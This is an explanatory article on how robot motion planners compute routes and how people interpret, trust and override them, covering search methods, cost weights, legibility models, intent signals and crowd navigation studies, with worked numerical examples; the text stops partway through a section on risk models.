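# How people perceive and override automated path planning

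## What does a motion planner do, and where can a person step in?

A motion planner is software that computes a route, or a route with timing, from a start to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Driverless cars, drones, humanoid robots and surgical robots all use one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal study of the problem to the 1970s and the wide use of planners on working machines to the 2000s. Somebody picks the destination, somebody may check the route before the machine sets off, and other people ride in the machine or walk in front of it. Whether a person is right to interfere depends a good deal on how the planner computed its route.

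### From a map to a route

A planner starts with a start point, a goal, a map of the places the robot cannot go, and a cost function, which is the formula it uses to score routes. Because the robot's shape affects where it fits, most planners work in a "configuration space", where each point represents one complete placement of the robot. For a round robot, the planner can enlarge every obstacle by the robot's radius and treat the robot as a dot. An L-shaped robot needs a third coordinate for its heading. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, such a robot hits an obstacle if it turns clockwise but gets through if it turns the other way, so a turn that looks wrong may be the only one the robot can make.

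A path is a line through space, and a trajectory is a path with timing, which sets how fast the robot moves at each point. A pedestrian will see a robot that crawls past very differently from one that follows the same path at full speed. Many systems first find a rough collision-free path and then smooth it into a trajectory that the machine can physically follow. The first step often ignores physical limits, such as the fact that a wheeled robot cannot slide sideways and a drone cannot stop instantly. Planners that respect these limits from the start can produce a more roundabout route, and the map alone won't show why.

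Planning also happens at two scales. Global planning uses a known map and can finish before the robot moves, while local planning uses sensors to cope with changing surroundings (*Trajectory planning in Dynamics Environment*, 2022). The local planner takes a stretch of the global route and works out a smooth trajectory along it. A delivery robot's choice of street comes from the global plan and a sudden swerve comes from the local one, so a person who changes the route will not necessarily stop the swerving.

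The cost function decides what "best" means. Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, built a planner for astronauts walking on the Moon and gave it four alternatives:

- Distance: the shortest route free of obstacles.
- Time: distance divided by walking speed, which depends on the slope.
- Metabolic cost: the rate at which the astronaut burns energy, multiplied by time.
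- Exploration cost: metabolic cost multiplied by a "sun score", which is low when the sun stands high and to the side of the walker.

By the published formula, the sun score runs from 1.5 in the best light to 5.5 in the worst, so the planner penalizes a walk straight into a low sun more than three times as heavily as an identical walk in good light. A detour to avoid the sun would be hard to explain on a map that shows only hills and boulders.

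### How planners search

A* (pronounced "A star") is the best-known form of graph search. It lays a grid over the map and links neighbouring free cells. For each cell *q* that the search reaches, it computes

f(q) = C(q) + h(q)

where C(q) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to *q*, and h(q) is an estimate of the cost still to come, often the straight-line distance to the goal. The search repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f, looks at its neighbours and records any cheaper way of reaching them. When it arrives at the goal, it traces the route backwards. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the result is the cheapest route on the grid.

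Zou and Borst (2025) point out in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* that the usual grid planner links each cell only to its eight neighbours, so the robot can turn only in steps of 45 degrees and the shortest routes on the grid are not truly the shortest. To reach a cell four columns across and two rows up, the robot makes two diagonal moves and two straight ones, a distance of 4.83 cell widths against 4.47 in a direct line. The order of those moves does not change the distance, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule can decide where the route bends. A coarse grid may also hide a narrow gap.

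Finer grids help, but they grow quickly. A robot arm with seven joints, at only ten positions per joint, already has ten million cells. This is why planners for complicated robots often use random sampling instead. The rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, grows a branching set of routes from the start:

1. Pick a random point in the space.
2. Find the nearest point already in the tree.
3. Extend a short branch from there towards the random point.
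4. Keep the branch if it hits nothing, and repeat until the tree reaches the goal.

The random points mostly give the tree directions to grow in, and the finished route is a chain of its branches. The basic method doesn't straighten the route, so it may zigzag across an empty room. A second run draws different points and grows a different tree, so the new route may pass an obstacle on the other side even if nothing in the room has changed. A car using basic RRT would be uncomfortable for passengers, according to *Adaptive Sampling Control in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicle* (2023).

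A later version, RRT*, rewires the tree whenever a new point allows a better connection, and its best route approaches the optimum as the number of samples grows. This does not guarantee a good route when the robot has only half a second to plan. Routes also need not vary between runs. Gammelli and colleagues report that some sampling planners keep their guarantees when they use carefully spaced, fixed points instead of random ones. They think this makes the planners more predictable and helps in certifying safety-critical systems.

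Potential-field methods guide the robot without a search. The planner treats the map as a landscape in which the goal is the lowest point and obstacles are hills, and the robot moves downhill. In a common version, the goal pulls harder the further away the robot is, while an obstacle pushes only within a set distance. The calculation is fast enough to repeat as new obstacles appear. However, the pull and the push can cancel out, so a robot that enters a U-shaped recess with the goal behind the far wall may stop there, even though the way round is open. Designers therefore often pair such local methods with a global planner, which supplies a rough route for them to refine, as *Neural Potential Field for Obstacle-Aware Local Motion Planning* (2023) describes.

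### When the best route looks wrong

Some odd routes come from the search method, while others correctly minimize the cost function. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. Route A crosses 6 cells, 3 of them steep, and route B crosses 8 cells, all flat. The cost of a route is its length plus a weight, w, for each steep cell, so A costs 6 + 3w and B always costs 8.

| Weight w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Planner's choice |
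|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | A |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | B |

Suppose a planner has w set to 0.5, but a user who has seen a robot tip over on a slope would set it to 1. At its setting, the planner correctly returns route A. With the user's value, A has a cost of 9, and the planner has missed a route with a cost of 8. More computing time would not resolve the difference, because both calculations are correct but use different values for how bad a steep cell is.

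The two routes tie at w = 2/3. Just below that value the planner picks A and just above it picks B, so a tiny change in w can send the robot along a completely different route. If the user rejects A and is weighing only length and steepness, the rejection shows only that the user's w is above 2/3. It could be 0.7 or 7. The user may also have rejected A for another reason, such as mud that the map does not show. Raising w would then make the planner pick B, but it would also cause needless detours around dry slopes later.

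Specialists face the same ambiguity. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues questioned 29 people with at least a year's experience of motion planning. Participants saw pairs of routes for a simulated household robot and explained why a planner might return one when the other was optimal. Their answers included the chosen cost weights, too few samples, the starting guess given to the algorithm, an object hidden from the viewer, and chance. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, running the planner again may fix the result of an unlucky run, but it will not correct the wrong weights.

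The planner's information may also be wrong or incomplete. Cummings and colleagues call automated planners "inherently brittle" because no model covers every relevant condition and maps are often incomplete. The main argument for keeping a person involved is that people sometimes have information the planner lacks. This argument is weaker when the person only feels that the route looks odd.

### Where people can act

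A person can first step in before the planner computes a route, by setting the goal, closing off areas, limiting speed or slope, and choosing the weights. In the example, changing w from 0.5 to 1 changes how the planner chooses every future route, including routes that nobody will look at.

After the planner proposes a route, a person can approve, reject or edit it. The lunar planner let users move, add and delete waypoints (points that the route must pass through) and displayed the new total cost. A user who drags route A onto the flat cells would see the cost rise from 7.5 to 8, a fairly small increase to accept if the slope is worse than the planner's weight implies.

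While the robot is moving, a person can nudge it, redirect it or stop it. They have less time to act at this stage, and the robot may already be committed to part of its route. Afterwards, a person can give feedback by rating the trip, reporting a fault or demonstrating a better route. This feedback may change later plans.

An override is any human action that rejects, replaces or changes the motion a planner has chosen. Deleting a waypoint and pressing the stop button are both overrides. Choosing the destination is not, because the planner has not yet chosen a motion. A takeover is an override in which the person takes direct control of a moving vehicle or robot.

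Either the driver or the system can start a takeover. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades these systems by level. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 ADS must alert a "fallback-ready user" to intervene, in good time, when it is about to leave its permitted operating conditions or detects a relevant failure. It must also disengage immediately if the driver requests it, but a driver who starts the takeover has to notice the problem without an alert.

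### Who the people are

What a person can change depends on their role. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, argued that interfaces built by robotics experts for other experts would not serve the wider range of people who would soon work with robots, and proposed giving people different information depending on their level of interaction. Researchers still use the roles that came out of this work. A supervisor watches the overall situation and changes goals or high-level plans, often for several robots at once. An operator works closer to the motion, but accounts differ on how close. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes the operator as working at the level of motor control, while *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) describes someone who triggers actions from an approved set and checks that the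 robot carries them out. This difference matters when comparing studies, because an "operator" may have a joystick in one study and only a menu in another.

Driverless vehicles add two more roles, the passenger and the remote assistant. A passenger rides in the vehicle without driving it. At Level 4, a driver who engages the system and stays in the car becomes a passenger, who can see the route closely but may be unable to change it except by asking the car to stop. A remote assistant gives information or advice from elsewhere while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that SAE's revised standard treats remote assistance separately from remote driving.

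Bystanders share a robot's space but are not involved in its task. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) notes that they need information about the robot's motion to avoid collisions and to feel safe. This makes legibility (how quickly and surely an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion) especially important to them. Bystanders usually have no controls, but they can change a robot's route by standing in it. A pedestrian who does this deliberately has overridden the robot, while one who happens to be in the way has only given the planner a new obstacle. The robot's sensors may be unable to distinguish the two.

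### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for errors in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, and they found that false alarms are a common cause. Accepting route A when the map has missed a landslide would be misuse. Rejecting every steep route from a planner that handles slopes well would be disuse. This second error is probably harder to notice because the robot still arrives, only later.

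*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It contrasts this with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See instead apply the term to trust, which they treat as an attitude, and use "reliance" for the behaviour. The distinction is useful when reading experiments because reliance doesn't always reflect trust. A busy supervisor may approve a doubtful route because there is no time to draw another, and a confident one may edit a route they would have trusted anyway. Trust can also be specific to one function. A person can reasonably rely on a planner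 to avoid walls and still check how it weighs slopes.

An override is not in itself evidence of good oversight. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes earlier search-and-rescue trials in which Robinson and colleagues compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to estimate what the robot would have done if left alone, not just count interventions.

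## Can people tell where a robot is going from the way it moves?

Before stopping or redirecting a robot, a person usually has to work out where it is heading. Bystanders often have to judge this from its motion alone. They tend to guess well when there are few possible goals and the robot's motion distinguishes between them, and less well when the goals are close together. Researchers have written formulas to predict these guesses, but so far the predictions only roughly match what real observers guess.

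### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two easily confused properties. Predictability is how well a motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how well an observer can infer the goal from the motion. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare predictable motion to the usual scrawl that anyone would expect in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting in a note that somebody else has to read.

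If a robot arm reaches straight for one of two bottles that stand close together, its motion would look almost the same for either bottle for much of the way. Most people would expect that straight reach if they knew which bottle was the goal. Bending away from the wrong bottle first reveals the goal sooner, but it looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal. The expected motion is sometimes also the clearest. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the efficient way to one end makes no sense as a way to the other.

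### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The observer has a list of possible goals and expects the robot to reach its goal cheaply, according to some cost function C. This is the observer's idea of cost, which may differ from the planner's. For a robot that started at S and has now reached Q, the probability of goal G is proportional to

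P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

where P(G) is how likely G seemed before the robot moved, and V_G is the cheapest cost of reaching G from a given point. The square bracket measures the detour, meaning how much more than necessary the robot will have spent if G turns out to be its goal. The bigger the detour, the less likely the goal. A final step scales the results so that they add up to 1.

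For example, a delivery robot might start at (0,0) in an open room and go to either table A at (3,4) or table B at (−3,4). Both tables are 5 units away and equally likely to be the destination before the robot moves, and shorter paths count as better.

If the robot drives straight towards A, it reaches (1.5,2) after 2.5 units and has 2.5 left, so the detour for A is zero. B is 4.92 units from that point, so the whole trip to B would be 7.42 units long, a detour of 2.42. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−2.42) = 0.089 for B. The probability of A is 1/1.089, or about 0.92.

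Now suppose the robot first swings out through (2.5,1.5). At that point it has travelled 2.915 units and has 2.550 left to A, a detour of 0.465 that makes the full trip about 9% longer than the straight one. For B the detour is 3.957. A's weight falls to 0.628 and B's to 0.019, so the probability of A is about 0.97. Exaggeration works here because the swing adds much more distance to a trip to B than to a trip to A.

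Some of this gain arises only because the robot has gone further by the second point. Comparing the two paths at equal distances is fairer:

| Distance travelled | Probability of A, straight path | Probability of A, swinging path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 2.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The advantage is largest near the start, when it is also most useful to someone deciding whether to step aside. The legibility score reflects this by averaging the probability of the true goal, G*, over the trip and giving more weight to early moments:

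legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the trip's duration, so the weight falls steadily to zero at arrival. The predictability score is exp(−C), which is highest for the path with the lowest C. In the example, the swinging path's predictability score is 63% of the straight path's.

### The first experiments

The 2014 journal version of this work reports an experiment with 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how closely it matched their drawing from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses earned more points.

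The more predictable paths scored an average of 0.8 points higher for matching expectations. The more legible paths earned an average of 6.75 points, compared with 5.73 for the others and 2.5 for random guessing. Predictability and legibility did prove to be different properties, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure. Dragan and Srinivasa attributed the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer.

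The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. Suppose the delivery robot drives to (10,4), 7 units beyond table A, before turning back. At that point the formula gives A a probability of 0.998, although the full trip is more than three times as long as necessary. A customer at A would probably have decided long before then that the robot was going somewhere else or was broken. The formula can't represent either possibility because it divides all the probability between A and B.

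Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting the cost of a legible path. They called the set of paths under the limit a "trust region" because the model of the observer can still be trusted there. In the example, a limit of 5.5 units would allow the path through (2.5,1.5) and rule out the one that goes to (10,4).

Researchers tested where the ceiling should be by showing people seven versions of a dot's path, from the most predictable to a heavily exaggerated one, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the ceiling reached 40, in that experiment's units, then levelled off and did not fall significantly even at 320. But many people had stopped the most exaggerated video almost at once, so this measure missed any confusion later in the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half before answering. Those who saw the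 most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw the version at 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

### Which goals does the observer have in mind?

The model needs a list of possible goals, and the planner's list may not match the observer's. If there is a third table, C, at (5,3), the probability of A when the robot is at (1.5,2) on the straight path drops from 0.92 to 0.55, because the robot might well be going to C. On the swinging path, A's probability is only 0.38 when the robot is at (2.5,1.5), because that point lies exactly on the way to C. If the planner's list omits C, a path meant to be clear will mislead people. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when three goals stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because a bend either way would suggest a neighbour.

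An observer's prior beliefs also affect the prediction. With only the original two tables, an observer who has learned that the robot goes to B four times out of five would give A a probability of 0.74 at (1.5,2), not 0.92.

In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach for objects. One table held 5 objects side by side and the other held 20, many bunched together. The robot stopped partway through each reach, and participants ranked the objects they thought it was reaching for. Their guesses were significantly worse on the cluttered table with both of the study's legible planners. The two planners performed about equally well on the tidy table, but in clutter a new one based on potential fields beat an established one, especially in the first part of the reach. The cluttered table had both more objects and tighter spacing,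 so the study can't show which contributed more to the worse guesses.

In their comments, participants differed on the ideal motion. Many wanted smoother movement and found sharp turns confusing, and many of these participants also suggested straight lines. Some disliked how the older planner kept the hand high before dropping it onto the target.

Someone walking towards a robot in a hallway mostly needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right, so a list of destinations may be the wrong set of goals to use. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled a passing side than when it signalled a destination, particularly if the robot updated the side as they approached. They also found these encounters less mentally and physically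 demanding. This seems a strong reason to choose the "goal" in the formula to suit the decision the observer has to make.

### What does the observer see?

The basic score also assumes that the observer watches the whole motion. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) drops this assumption in a planner for restaurant robots. The planner predicts the route people would expect the robot to take to each customer and penalizes moving in the same direction as the routes to the wrong customers. It counts only the parts of the path within the target customer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and penalizes leaving that view.

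The evaluation used simulated videos from a customer's viewpoint. Each of the 132 online participants saw only one planner, in three clips that covered the first three quarters of the trip. After each clip, they said whether the robot was coming to them or to the other person, or that they were not sure. The clips were weighted 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in the score, so early answers counted most. The confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary one. The gain came entirely from the first two clips, and by the third the planners did not differ significantly.

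That is a useful head start for a customer, though Amirian and colleagues had hoped for a score between 0.8 and 1. They also warn that the penalty can make the robot zigzag to avoid resembling the wrong routes. An observer may find the zigzag harder to interpret than the ordinary route.

People in corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing the costs in the observer model by a number, λ, which is larger for a more distracted person. With λ at 5, the probability of A in the two-table example falls to 0.62 at (1.5,2) on the straight path and 0.67 at (2.5,1.5) on the swinging one. Both approach 0.5 as λ grows, so swinging out does not help someone who is not watching at all.

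In a second hallway study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently show a benefit. People may adjust to a robot's motion without being able to report much about it. Most laboratory tests would miss this, because participants have to watch the robot and then name its goal.

### What kind of motion do people expect?

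The assumption that people expect efficient motion is probably the hardest to defend. In the 2013 experiment, HERB's supposedly predictable reach was no more expected than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third imagined it pushing against the other object for support. All five had reasons for the paths they described, but none of them were thinking of the researchers' cost function.

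A planner that isn't designed to communicate may also break the assumption, and an observer who reasons sensibly from the robot's motion can then infer the wrong goal. A zigzagging RRT route can veer towards one table and then another, and the observer model would treat each turn as evidence about the goal. A robot that correctly avoids a steep patch will look as if it is heading elsewhere to someone who can't see the slope.

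Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten legibility formulas with human guesses. They made robot-arm motions by hand so that no formula would be tested only on its own best path. In the first dataset, 640 people watched parts of eight motions on video and guessed which of three objects the arm would pick up. The correlations between the formulas' scores and the guesses were mostly around 0.5 in absolute value, and some were negative. The formulas with negative correlations penalized longer paths, whereas people guessed better after seeing more of the path.

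The second dataset covered two simulated motions, which 102 people saw from one of three angles. The angle affected how well people guessed, but only two of the ten formulas accounted for it. The original score from Dragan and colleagues ranked the two motions in the wrong order, rating the straight one as more legible. Two motions are too few to reject a formula, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high legibility score as proof that people will understand a robot.

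### Planners with a legibility setting

Recent planners let a designer choose how expressive a robot's motion should be. Many use diffusion, in which a model learns from example paths and then turns random noise into a new path through many small corrections. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated a wide range of curved paths, ranked them by a legibility score and labelled them from −1 to 1. The trained model takes a label as input. A label of 1 is meant to produce the most legible path, −1 the most ambiguous, and 0 a predictable one. A second model converts the path into robot actions.

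The scores changed smoothly as the setting went up. However, the label is based on a path's legibility rank, so 0 is the middle of the ranking and may not be the shortest or most expected path. All the tests were in simulation and used formulas instead of human observers to score the paths.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, automated the choice between legible and efficient paths. Their system draws an ellipse around the area between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and produces a legible path. Otherwise it produces an efficient one. The designer sets the size of the ellipse and supplies the examples of each kind of path.

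In simulated navigation with two goals, the researchers compared the new system with an earlier planner that always exaggerates its movements. On a combined measure of legibility and efficiency, the new system scored 0.59 in ambiguous scenes, slightly below the earlier planner's 0.62. In clear scenes, it scored 0.76 against 0.32 because it avoided the earlier planner's unnecessary detours. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot arm, but left tests with human observers for later.

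Both studies measured legibility partly by the robot's distance from the wrong goal, with early distance counting most. Such a score would reward the absurd trip to (10,4). The evidence so far shows only that the planners can score well on a numerical measure. They may well produce motion that people find clear, and saving exaggeration for ambiguous scenes seems sensible.

Designers can also use these methods for other purposes. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers motion that deliberately hides the robot's goal when several observers have limited views. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's motion shows which goal it has inferred for its user. This could make a wrong inference easier to spot and correct.

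### Adding lights, text and speech

A robot can also signal what it is about to do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot, in scenes such as a crosswalk and a turn. Each of 210 people watched ten short videos, predicted the robot's next move from six options, and rated their confidence and how much they trusted the robot to move safely. The robot's underlying path stayed the same within each scene. The "motion" condition added leaning, crouching and limb movements, so the study tested body language rather than the legible paths described above.

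With no signal, people were correct about 14% of the time, roughly what random guessing among six options would give. Accuracy was about 44% with body movements, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. The high accuracy with text is unsurprising, since a display reading "turning left" nearly gives the answer. People were no more accurate with a combination of signals that agreed than with the explicit signals alone.

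Body movements tripled the share of correct answers, but viewers' average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Average trust ranged from about 4.5 with no signal to just over 5 with text or speech, but the differences were not statistically significant. Knowing what a robot will do next does not necessarily make it seem safer, and perhaps it shouldn't, because a person may correctly predict a move they dislike.

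Signals can also show the path itself. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes earlier work in which Chadalavada and colleagues projected a robotic forklift's planned path and the space it would occupy. The projections improved people's response times and made them feel safer. The paper also cites Hetherington and colleagues, who found projected arrows more socially acceptable than flashing lights. Bautista and colleagues found that newcomers in a narrow hallway wanted the robot to tell them what to do, while experienced users preferred it to say what it was going to do.

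Studies that use online videos may overestimate how well people understand a robot's signals. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, ran nearly the same test online with 100 people and in a Munich science museum with 139. A mobile robot signalled with LED strips, or with a small humanoid mounted on top that turned its head, pointed and spoke. People understood the humanoid better overall, especially when it announced a turn. The LEDs worked well enough for simple messages such as an error. In the museum, people understood the signals less well and felt less confident about their answers, and the LEDs were affected most.

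An experimenter triggered the museum robot's signals by remote control. An autonomous robot would have to signal a turn before its local planner had finished reacting to the people nearby. If it then replanned and went straight, the signal would be wrong even if people had understood it clearly.

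## How do people who share its space respond to a robot's path?

Robots and the pedestrians, co-workers and drivers around them affect each other's motion. In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018) drove a mobile robot across a stream of people walking along a corridor. People slowed down on average, and slowed more when the robot moved faster. A planner that doesn't account for this mutual influence can get stuck in a crowd that a person would walk through easily.

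### The freezing-robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing-robot problem". Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

One cause is that predictions of where people will go become less certain the further ahead they are made. Suppose two people walk towards a robot with 2 metres between them, and the planner's margin of error for each person grows by half a metre for each second it predicts ahead. From two seconds ahead onward, the margins fill the whole gap, so the planner finds no way between them.

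Better predictions help in a thin crowd, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot in a dense one can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is heading. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap on their present course. They may be willing to let the robot through, but a planner can't account for this if its predictions don't depend on the robot's own movements. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that a robot needs to model how it and the people around it jointly avoid collisions.

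Trautman's planner does this by predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together. It scores each combination of paths by

∏ p(path) × ∏ (1 − α exp(−d / 2h²))

The first product multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths, each considered without regard to anyone else. The second has one factor for each pair of people, or person and robot, at each moment. In each factor, d is the distance between the pair, α sets the strength of the penalty, and h sets its reach. When α is close to 1, the factor is almost zero for a collision and close to 1 for a pair far apart. The robot follows its own path from the best combination of paths it finds, and the planner repeats the calculation about ten times a second.

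For example, suppose two people block the direct path to a robot's goal. Without considering the robot, the planner assigns a probability of 0.7 to the people staying together and 0.3 to them drifting apart. It assigns 0.9 to the robot taking the direct path and 0.1 to it taking a detour. For simplicity, the penalty factor is 0.02 for a collision and 1 otherwise.

| People | Robot | Score |
|---|---|---|
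| Stay together | Goes straight | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.013 |
| Drift apart | Goes straight | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Stay together | Takes the detour | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Drift apart | Takes the detour | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

A planner that treats people as obstacles would assume the pair will stay together and send the robot around them. The cooperative planner sends it straight ahead. The scores imply a 96% chance that the people will part if the robot goes straight. That estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption that people avoid collisions, because neither person has moved aside yet. If they were only 10% likely to drift apart to begin with, the two routes would score the same.

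### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman tested the planner in a Caltech dining hall over about three months. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor at lunchtime, at no more than 0.3 metres per second, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. Signs at the entrances warned people about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Trautman followed the robot on every run and stopped it if it seemed about to hit a person or a wall. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe.

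The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the full cooperative planner in 19% of 108. A simpler cooperative version, with cruder predictions of each person's path, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. This suggests allowing for cooperation mattered more than predicting each person's path accurately. The non-cooperative planner often sent the robot creeping along the walls to avoid people, but the robot's steering was not precise enough for that. A third planner, which only adjusted the robot's speed along a straight line, mostly waited for the crowd to thin out. It made no progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

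The difference is large, but the person judging the runs had also designed the planner, and someone walking behind the robot probably affected how diners behaved. In the densest crowds, above roughly 0.8 people per square metre, even the full cooperative planner was unsafe in all five of its runs, and the non-cooperative one was unsafe in 15 of 16. The thesis describes the cooperative planner as comparable with human remote operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives 0.8 for that density, which fits the safety results better.

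Planners that ignore cooperation can still be useful. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes two museum guide robots from the late 1990s, RHINO and MINERVA, which served thousands of tour requests even though they treated visitors as obstacles that would not react. According to the survey, such robots tend to get in people's way. They can also end up in a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot surprises a person, the person reacts in a way the planner did not predict, and the two sidestep back and forth.

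Recordings of pedestrians are a poor test of cooperation because the people in them can't respond to the robot. Many crowd simulators unrealistically assume that everyone follows the same rules and knows where everyone else is. Experiments with people walking or working beside a robot are therefore especially useful.

### Who makes room for whom?

In their hallway experiments, Goyal and colleagues also measured who did the avoiding. In the first study, each participant met the robot head-on in a hallway 2 metres wide while it used each of five strategies. For each encounter, the researchers calculated how long before the person and robot were closest they were securely on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated how much of the avoidance came from the robot's changes of speed and direction.

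| Robot's strategy | Time on a safe course before passing (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the side on which the two are already starting to pass | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Picks the side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Signals nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
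| Signals its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Even with the best strategy, people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding. This may be partly because the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, while people walked at about 1.1.

People's ratings of a robot sometimes didn't match how they moved around it. When the robot signalled a random side, people were on a safe course almost a second earlier than when it signalled nothing, and they changed speed less abruptly. Yet they rated the two robots as equally competent, and one participant complained that the random-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading, and these ratings did not differ significantly between any of the strategies.

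The gap was wider among the distracted pedestrians in the second study, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Their time on a safe course was 2.35 seconds with the first strategy in the table and 0.81 seconds with no signal, but their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

It is harder to say why the two adaptive strategies did well, because each signalled a side and also accommodated the person's choice. The random-side robot ignored both the person's preference and the usual convention about which side to pass on, yet people coordinated with it better than with a robot that gave no signal. Early signalling therefore seems to help by itself, but the higher ratings may depend on the robot responding to the person.

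Behaviour and opinion agreed in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), an experiment that compared a robot that adapted its motions to people with one that always took the shortest path. Participants doing a shared task with the adaptive robot finished 5.57% faster and stayed 15.1% further from it on average. The person and the robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. A cost function that counts only the robot's own distance would have favoured the shortest-path robot, even though the pair finished the job more slowly with it.

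### Which risks do people accept on a route?

A planner may also need to know which routes people would choose in a crowd, to predict their movements or to pick a route they would find sensible. The simplest model is expected risk, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Conditional value at risk is more cautious and averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

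Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is meant to describe how people actually choose. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Each extra unit of loss matters less than the one before. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for rare events and too low for likely ones. It is called "cumulative" because it ranks the possible outcomes and weights the probability of doing at least as well or as badly as each one.

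The three models can lead to different answers for simple choices. For prospect theory, the table uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses, which give a 5% probability a weight of about 0.11 and a 90% probability a weight of 0.77. A loss of x counts as x to the power of 0.88. In each cell, the option with the lower score is the preferred one.

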